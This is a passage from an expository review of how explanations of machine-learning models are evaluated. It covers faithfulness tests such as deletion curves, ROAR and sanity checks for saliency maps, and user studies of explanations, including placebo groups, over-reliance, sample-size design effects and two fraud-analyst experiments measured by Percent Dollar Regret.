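Researchers can also delete the pixels the map ranks least important first. If the map is good, the model's score should fall slowly. If the curve looks no better than one for a random order, the map's ranking is of little value for that model and deletion method, but a good curve is harder to interpret.

As with the black rectangle over the bird's wing, the output may change because the altered input is strange rather than because the deleted information mattered. In lending, for example, replacing an applicant's age with the average could produce a record of a 38-year-old with 40 years of credit history.

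Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a standard network that correctly classified 76.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, so most of the fall must have occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged images.

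Their solution was to retrain every time, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and train several times at each one to average out chance.

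A heat map scores better the more accuracy falls when the inputs it ranks highest are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested this procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

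On three photograph datasets, gradients and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine heat maps from many slightly noisy copies of an image did much better.

One problem with retraining is that the network being tested is not the one the heat maps explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too. They also note that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a heat map marks exactly the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can use to recognise the bird.

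*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a more damaging result. It compares two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species, neither of which uses any information about the network. The retrained network was still 71% accurate after half the pixels were deleted in a random scatter, but 28% accurate after a single random rectangle covering half the picture was deleted. A large fall in accuracy can therefore come from the shape of the deleted area alone.

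The researchers then blurred heat maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about what the network did. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some improvements were small, so a good score may mean only that the heat map is smooth.

### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test damages the model and leaves the input unchanged. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first is the random-weights check that XRAI failed on chest X-rays. In the second, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2. The researcher then trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of these labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should look different from those of a properly trained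 network.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that marks outlines without a trained model. People found such maps convincing because they usually expect a network to use an object's outline.

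For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several parts of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. Someone looking at the picture might not notice the change.

A method that clearly fails a randomization test is unsuitable for any purpose that depends on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If the explanations stay the same after a model is trained on the reassigned diagnoses, the explanations do not reflect the relationship between scans and diagnoses. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model's weights in some way. Software that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass.

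A method may fail the weight check partly because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with some networks trained to name one and some the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer and looked different for an untrained network. In a picture with one object, a good map and an edge detector will probably both mark that object, so the original check may have been too strict for some methods.

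### How badly the measures disagree in practice

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the measures gave consistent results, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They trained one network on small photographs in ten categories, then scored four heat-map methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images.

The measures ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for a deletion curve, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. The method with the best average could therefore be a poor choice for a single image, such as the scan a doctor is reading.

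Small details of the test also changed which method came top. When the most important pixels were deleted first, SHAP came top if random colours replaced them, but a different method came top if the average colour did. Deleting the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector did very well. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it did well because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, where deletion does little damage. They tested only one network and warn that their results may not hold for others.

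In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the US bank Capital One found similar trouble in tabular data, which matters more to lenders. They began with a simple model whose correct explanations they could calculate, then swapped a growing share of those explanations between cases. The scores from a good measure should get steadily worse as this share rises.

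Only one of the three measures, a deletion curve that tracked the model's accuracy, followed the expected order. PGI, which did not, is the average change in the output after small random changes to the inputs with the highest importance scores. The third measure rates each explanation by its similarity to the other candidates. Its scores hardly changed until half the explanations were wrong, and a bad explanation will score well if most of the other candidates are bad in the same way.

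On a dataset of spam emails, one version of PGI ranked random scores above an explanation from integrated gradients. The best-ranked version of integrated gradients also changed with the number of inputs the researchers altered. One version ranked first for up to 11 inputs, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41.

Faithfulness measures also disagree about written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to written explanations for a set of commonsense questions, using four language models. The tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

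### Different claims or bad measures?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a list of reasons can be read as more than one claim. "Missed card payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough to cause it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, which is false in the example above because removing the payment changes nothing. Sufficiency tests the second, which is at least partly true.

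They rewrote eight existing measures in a common form, and found that the measures differ in three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. Five of the eight show the pattern:

| Measure | Comparison | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The predicted fall matches the actual fall | Average |
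| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs removed | Larger predicted falls go with larger actual falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score falls | One comparison only |
| Deletion curve | Top-ranked inputs removed, more at each step | The score falls early | Average over steps |
| Sufficiency | Only the named inputs kept | The score stays high | One comparison only |

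ROAR does not fit the scheme, because it replaces the model as well as the input.

On this view, the choice of faithfulness measure has to be justified by the setting, which includes the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and its purpose, because there is no one true measure to find. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit, and find that the setting justifies some choices but leaves others open.

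Other researchers are more critical: Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" in a 2025 paper quoted by Shanklin and colleagues. In their 2026 paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that studies of the measures consistently find limited reliability, and they prefer to use artificial data with the correct answer built in.

The two views seem right about different cases. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because they test different claims, so more careful measurement would not remove the conflict. PGI's poor result may partly have the same cause. In a weighted sum, a small change to an input changes the total by that change times the weight, whatever the input's value. Barr and colleagues' reference explanations instead multiplied each weight by the input's value. PGI therefore tested which inputs the model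 was most sensitive to, while the explanations described how much each input had contributed.

It is much harder to defend a measure that rewards blurring, or one whose top-ranked method changes with the colour used to replace deleted pixels. People don't read a heat map to learn how the network would respond to random colours, or how far its output would fall because an altered input is strange. A lender or hospital choosing a measure would need to decide what its explanations are meant to show, then check that the measure gives a worse score when someone deliberately spoils a correct explanation of that kind.

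A newer approach makes an explanation's claims explicit before testing them. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an explanation of how a computer-controlled player behaves in a video game. The language model wrote five predictions of what the player would do if specific details of the situation were different. The researchers then made those changes, ran the player, and counted the correct predictions. Explanations from their own method, which tests draft claims against the model being explained and removes the ones that fail, scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method.

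The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than a detailed one. Kim and colleagues also warn against relying on familiar tabular datasets for this kind of test. A language model may already know which applicants are usually considered bad risks, so it could correctly predict a credit model's refusals without using the explanation.

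## How can a study show that an explanation helps its user?

Amarasinghe and colleagues list four things that an experiment needs if it is to show whether an explanation improves its user's decisions:

- the task that people do at work, scored by the measure their organisation cares about
- data from that workplace, including its gaps and errors
- the people who do the job, whose performance without the AI is also the level that the AI has to beat
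- an inference strategy, meaning comparison groups, sample sizes and statistics that can isolate what the explanation adds

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), required only a real problem, real data and real users. These criteria are not enough, because a study can meet all three without showing whether the explanations had any effect.

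### Five anaesthetists and a missing group

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested Prescience, a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and shows which factors raise or lower that risk, such as a high body mass index or shallow breaths. Five anaesthetists estimated the same risk using recorded data from past operations. In 198 cases they used data from before the operation to estimate the risk at any point during it, and in 523 they estimated the risk over the next five minutes of an operation. Each doctor had Prescience's help for about half of the cases.

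Each score below is the chance that a case in which oxygen fell got a higher risk estimate than one in which it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with risk estimate and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with help, but they never saw the risk estimate without the explanation, so the study gives no evidence of what the explanations added, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out. A doctor who ignored the explanations and copied Prescience's estimate every time would have beaten the average of the doctors who saw both. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded doctors to use a good estimate, had no effect,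 or made their predictions worse.

### Four groups

An experiment can separate these possibilities if it has four groups:

| What the group sees | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The case, with no AI | (starting point) |
| The case and the AI's output | The effect of the output |
| The case, the output and a placebo explanation | The effect of seeing any explanation |
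| The case, the output and the real explanation | The effect of what the explanation contains |

A study needs a placebo explanation, meaning a random or irrelevant one, because people may slow down or feel surer of themselves just because there is something to read. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, reports that studies commonly use a group without explanations for comparison, and that only some add random or uninformative explanations. It also cites evidence that even meaningless numbers can make people, including AI experts, trust an AI too much.

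There are several ways to make a placebo, and they don't all control for the same thing. In one condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues showed fraud analysts inputs picked at random, and in another, irrelevant details. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment on learning chess that used empty restatements such as "This move is the most advantageous". The useful explanation of the same move was that the pawn attacks the king and a rook at once. A researcher could also show a genuine explanation from a different case, which would have the right length and vocabulary.

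A random explanation may mislead people, so a real one could outperform it just by doing less harm. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski and colleagues argue for this kind of reason that random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline, because they differ from explanations that add nothing. Restatements are harmless, but a user may soon notice that they are empty and stop reading. Because no placebo is perfect, a study still needs the group that sees only the AI's output.

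*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo to find out why written explanations of electricity forecasts raised users' confidence. The presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content, and the explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. However, the "users" were two language models, so the experiment is better evidence for the placebo design than for how people behave.

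### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | The organisation's own measure | Can hide gains and losses that cancel out |
| Time | Time per decision | Faster decisions may be less careful |
| Error detection | Share of wrong AI outputs that users reject | Needs enough wrong outputs |
| Prediction of the model | Share of the model's outputs that users predict correctly | Few jobs involve doing this |
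| Appropriate reliance | Acceptance of right and wrong outputs | One combined figure can mislead |
| Confidence | Users' ratings of their own decisions | Can rise when decisions don't improve |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire | Partly reflects how well the user did |

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a common human-grounded test, in which people predict the model's output, with a real decision. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

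In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's judgement of the fat content of meals, with explanations that either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, but 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. A developer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance, and one who asked the people making real decisions which explanations they preferred would have chosen the kind that helped them catch fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two, so it would not have revealed the problem either.

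Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud as they made the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, unlike the majority in the silent version. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations, so thinking aloud may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

### Why satisfaction misleads

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. One group got no explanation. Another got placebo explanations, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later because the monthly payments will be higher. All three groups then did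 ten more scenarios without help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, yet both were equally satisfied with the AI. The lack of a significant difference in satisfaction might only mean that a study is too small, so the researchers ran a separate test and found that the two averages were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

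Participants' satisfaction with the practice session depended more on how well they did than on which explanations they saw. This is a problem for any satisfaction survey, since users may credit an explanation for success that came from an easy task. Satisfaction with the AI itself was unrelated to performance, so it was no better a guide to whether the explanations helped.

The evidence that useful explanations beat no explanation was weaker. Participants who got useful explanations did not make significantly fewer errors, but they earned significantly higher bonuses, which depended on accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand to teach people about pensions, so the experiment tests satisfaction as a measure, not any explanation method. In the chess experiment, useful explanations similarly led to better test scores than placebos did, but satisfaction ratings did not differ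 significantly. Its abstract says that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality, but participants who got placebos were no more satisfied than those who got nothing.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Someone may have to use a system they distrust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Ratings are still worth collecting because people may abandon a tool they dislike, but ratings can't show that the tool improves decisions.

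### When accuracy hides over-reliance

Users rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. An explanation can raise users' accuracy while making over-reliance much worse.

Suppose an AI recommends approval or refusal for 100 loans and is right on 80. There are only two choices, so a loan officer who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision.

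| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 8 = 78 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Over-reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Under-reliance | 10/80 = 12.5% | 2/80 = 2.5% |

With explanations, the officers' accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, which is what the AI would have scored on its own, but they catch only two of its mistakes instead of eight. The explanations have made them more likely to accept the AI's outputs, whether right or wrong. They accepted right outputs 27.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones without explanations, but only 7.5 points more often with them.

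The explanations prevented eight mistaken rejections of the AI's output but caused six mistaken acceptances. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. If a mistaken acceptance costs twice as much as a mistaken rejection, the explanations cost the lender more than they saved.

Whether the explanations help also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right on only 60 loans and the officers accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, they would average 68.5 correct decisions without explanations and 62.5 with them. The two averages are equal when the AI is right on 75 loans. Explanations that appear helpful in a trial could therefore become harmful if the economy changes and the model gets less accurate.

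*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a milder version of this pattern. Explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

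Simple acceptance rates have another weakness. An officer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without any AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore looks only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. This requires users to answer once before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards, which makes it possible to calculate two rates that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits to Schemmer and colleagues:

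relative AI reliance = (user switches to the right answer) / (user was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (user keeps the right answer) / (user was right at first and the AI was wrong)

An explanation can make people better at accepting an AI's correct advice (relative AI reliance) but worse at rejecting its wrong advice (relative self-reliance). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These ranges are too wide to establish the size of the effects, but they suggest that the examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

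### How many people, and how many cases?

Lundberg and colleagues had hundreds of cases but only five anaesthetists. They calculated statistical significance by resampling the cases but not the anaesthetists. Their results therefore support a claim about how these five would do on similar cases, but hardly support any claim about anaesthetists in general.

Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, because some people are more skilled or more cautious than others. A hundred decisions by one doctor are less informative about doctors than one decision each by a hundred. The design effect measures the loss:

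design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if knowing who made a decision says nothing about whether it was right, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.1:

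| Design | Total decisions | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doctors, 100 cases each | 500 | 10.9 | 46 |
| 50 doctors, 10 cases each | 500 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 100 doctors, 5 cases each | 500 | 1.4 | 357 |

Adding cases hardly helps the first design. Even if five doctors each judged a million cases, their decisions would provide no more information than 5/0.1 = 50 independent decisions.

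The formula applies when each person belongs to only one group, or when a study estimates how well people do on average. Even a small ρ can matter. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised accuracy from 68% among 19 people who saw only the AI's output to 74% among 65 who also saw explanations. Their test seems to have treated the 2,016 decisions of these 84 people as independent. With 24 decisions per person, a ρ of just 0.015 would make the result lose statistical significance. Shymanski and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each person's errors before comparing the groups.

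The formula does not apply when each person works both with and without the explanation, as the anaesthetists did with Prescience. A doctor's general skill then affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out. The important quantity is instead how much the benefit varies between doctors. If explanations help three doctors and hinder two, thousands of cases will give a precise average for those five but little evidence about whether a sixth would benefit.

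Few studies include many experts. Most of the 31 evaluations of medical systems reviewed in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) had fewer than 25 clinicians. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A small sample is less of a problem if the question is about a particular team. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three fraud analysts, but they were all the analysts available for the work.

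### Error rates, order and learning

If an AI is right 98% of the time, 100 typical cases contain about two mistakes, too few to measure over-reliance. Researchers can include extra mistakes, but people probably become more watchful after seeing a lot of them. Reporting the acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately lets readers recalculate accuracy for a realistic error rate, though this doesn't correct for a change in how watchful people were. The timing of mistakes also matters, since an early one may put users on their guard. Buçinca and colleagues placed the AI's errors at the same six points in the sequence for every participant.

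Researchers also have to choose what share of the cases will have the condition that users are looking for. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately showed the anaesthetists a set in which oxygen fell too low in about half of the whole-operation cases and about a third of the five-minute ones. Doctors who see so many problems may judge risk differently from doctors in an ordinary operating theatre.

It is easiest to see what the AI changed when users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked in steps like this. But answering first can itself improve decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to a preliminary answer. An explanation tested this way may therefore seem safer than it would be in software that shows the AI's output immediately. A study of such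 software should also show the output immediately and use the group without AI to estimate what users would have decided by themselves, although this gives only an average, not an answer for each case.

People also improve with practice and get tired. If everyone sees the explanations last, these changes can look like effects of the explanations. Researchers can vary the order between participants, but the length of the study still matters. In the Shymanski and colleagues chess experiment, a higher score meant solving a puzzle faster and in fewer moves:

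| Explanation during practice | Practice score | Test score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On average, the placebo group did best during practice and worst in the test. The groups were small, with at most 25 people each in the test, but a study that ended after the practice session would have found nothing wrong with the placebos.

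Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because users may need time to learn which explanations deserve attention. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest training people with each kind of explanation, giving them feedback on their performance, and measuring only the decisions they make after that.

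## Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Online retailers use models to score card payments for fraud risk, and ask people to review the doubtful ones. At one large retailer, the model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The software approves payments below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. They can see the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. Explanations seem promising here, because the scores are inconclusive and the analysts have knowledge that the model lacks.

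Two linked experiments tested this with the retailer's own model and the same three professional fraud analysts.

### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 past payments in three stages. The analysts first saw only the data about each payment, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models) or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each decision tree and credits every change in the predicted risk to the input tested at that branch. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest scores, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

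Half of the payments were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and they could only approve or decline.

| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 50.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 43.0 |

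The score made the analysts faster but apparently less accurate. Their accuracy with it was 51%, barely above the 50% they would have got by approving everything. A drop this large would occur about 8% of the time if the score had no effect, which counts as significant under the researchers' fairly lenient 10% threshold. Accuracy was higher with each of the three kinds of explanation than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

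The three methods often produced different explanations for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter explanations shared fewer than 1.5 of their six inputs. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, perhaps because its explanations were so repetitive. Even so, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods.

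### A more realistic version

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several researchers from the first experiment, brought back the same analysts and showed them new payments from the same retailer. They changed much of the design:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate among reviewed payments |
| Payments per group | 200 or 300 | 500 |
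| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Main measure of decisions | Accuracy | Revenue lost |

Escalating a payment means passing it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer. The random placebo used the model's own inputs, so it looked plausible. The irrelevant placebo listed true facts such as the house number or the number of cents in the price. Both used red and green at random.

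### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a blocked sale as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = 1 − (revenue realised / revenue possible)

They estimated the value of each outcome from sales data and conversations with the analysts. For a payment of value *v*:

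- **Approving a legitimate payment** brings in *v* now and λ*v* in later purchases. With λ = 3, the total is 4*v*.
- **Blocking a legitimate payment** loses the sale with probability β = 0.5 and the customer's later purchases with probability δ = 0.1. The expected revenue is 0.5*v* + 0.9 × 3*v* = 3.2*v*, which is 0.8*v* less than approving it.
- **Approving a fraudulent payment** costs α*v*, with α = 3. This covers the lost goods, fees and penalties, and the risk of attracting more fraud.
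- **Blocking a fraudulent payment** neither gains nor loses anything.

Adding up the losses and dividing by the possible revenue gives:

PDR = [ (β + δλ) × value of legitimate payments blocked + α × value of frauds approved ] / [ (1 + λ) × value of all legitimate payments ]

The paper gives α as −3. That would be correct for revenue, because an approved fraud changes revenue by −3*v*, but the formula above adds up losses, so α should be +3.

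Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100 each, two of them fraudulent. Deciding all ten correctly would be worth 8 × 4 × $100 = $3,200.

| Mistakes | Accuracy | Revenue lost | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked sale and one missed fraud | 80% | $80 + $300 = $380 | 11.9% |
| Two blocked sales | 80% | $80 + $80 = $160 | 5% |

With α = −3, the first row would come to −6.9%, as if missing a fraud were better than making no mistakes.

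Some of the values are guesses. For example, Amarasinghe and colleagues set β at 0.5 because they could not tell from their data how often a blocked customer paid with another card. They therefore tried many other combinations of values, with a missed fraud costing between one and six times the payment, and found no significant difference in PDR between groups for any of them.

### What the explanations changed

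The mean times below include an assumed ten minutes for every escalated payment. The last column excludes this time to estimate how long the analysts themselves spent.

| What analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean time (seconds) | Without escalation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
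| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random placebo | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant placebo | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score cut the mean decision time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. About 22 of those 28 seconds came from fewer escalations, so the reduction depends heavily on the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes. Accuracy rose by almost six points but PDR hardly changed, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales without catching more fraud.

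Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and both differences were significant.

Accuracy would have been a poor guide here. Approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any group of decisions in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, approving them all would have given a PDR of about 13%, worse than any group's. Decisions made with LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest PDR.

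The analysts caught about 39% of frauds with the three explanation methods, compared with 49% with the score alone. Each group contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference may be due to chance. The true change is roughly between a fall of 21 percentage points and a rise of 1 point in the share of frauds caught. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out some harm.

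Decisions were no better with real explanations than with placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos, which came last. That would explain why the mean time was lower with the random placebo than with TreeSHAP, but so would the lower escalation rate. Without the ten-minute penalties for escalation, the analysts spent about as long on payments with the random placebo as with TreeSHAP.

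The analysts were still more confident when they had real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, and the last two increases were significant. With placebo explanations, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had no model at all. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this didn't help them judge which payments were fraudulent.

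### What the analysts said they needed

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One used them to find parts of the data worth checking, as long as they usually matched experience. Another stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and double-checked them, and expected to work faster as trust grew.

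The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. A list of six inputs provided none of this and mostly added to what they had to read.

The analysts also said that their goals vary. Managers tell them what to prioritise, and the pressure to decide quickly changes on days such as Black Friday. A single set of values for PDR cannot reflect this.

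### How far the results go

The results are mainly evidence about these three analysts, who reviewed only those of one retailer's payments for which the model's score was inconclusive. Explanations might be more helpful when a score is very high and the reasons for it are clearer.

Because the stages always came in the same order, some of the time saved with the score may be due to practice. Practice should also have made the analysts faster by the time they saw explanations, which makes the slowdown more convincing. But at least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work, so the slowdown could be smaller in ordinary use. They also received no feedback on their decisions, unlike in their real jobs.

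Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve decisions in either experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the first experiment, which they say showed that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran that experiment, reported no significant difference between any explanation method and the score alone.

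The experiments differ more clearly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. How common fraud was in each sample affects accuracy but doesn't explain the reversal. If the analysts in the second experiment had made errors at the same rates on a sample that was half fraudulent, the score would still have raised their accuracy, from about 65% to 69%.

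The analysts may have used the score differently when fraud was rarer or when they could escalate. They had also already worked with scores and explanations in the first experiment. The first result may have been partly chance. Because so much changed at once, the two experiments cannot establish which change mattered, but they show that a finding from a simplified version of a job may not hold in a more realistic one, even with the same people, model and employer.

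### Tests from 2026

The most direct successor is a larger experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight versions of SHAP. The versions differ in how they fill in a missing input. For example, one sets it to zero and another draws values from similar cases. The 37 participants made 3,735 decisions, some with an explanation and some without. One of the five tasks used real card payments, and the others concerned credit, income and health in pregnancy.

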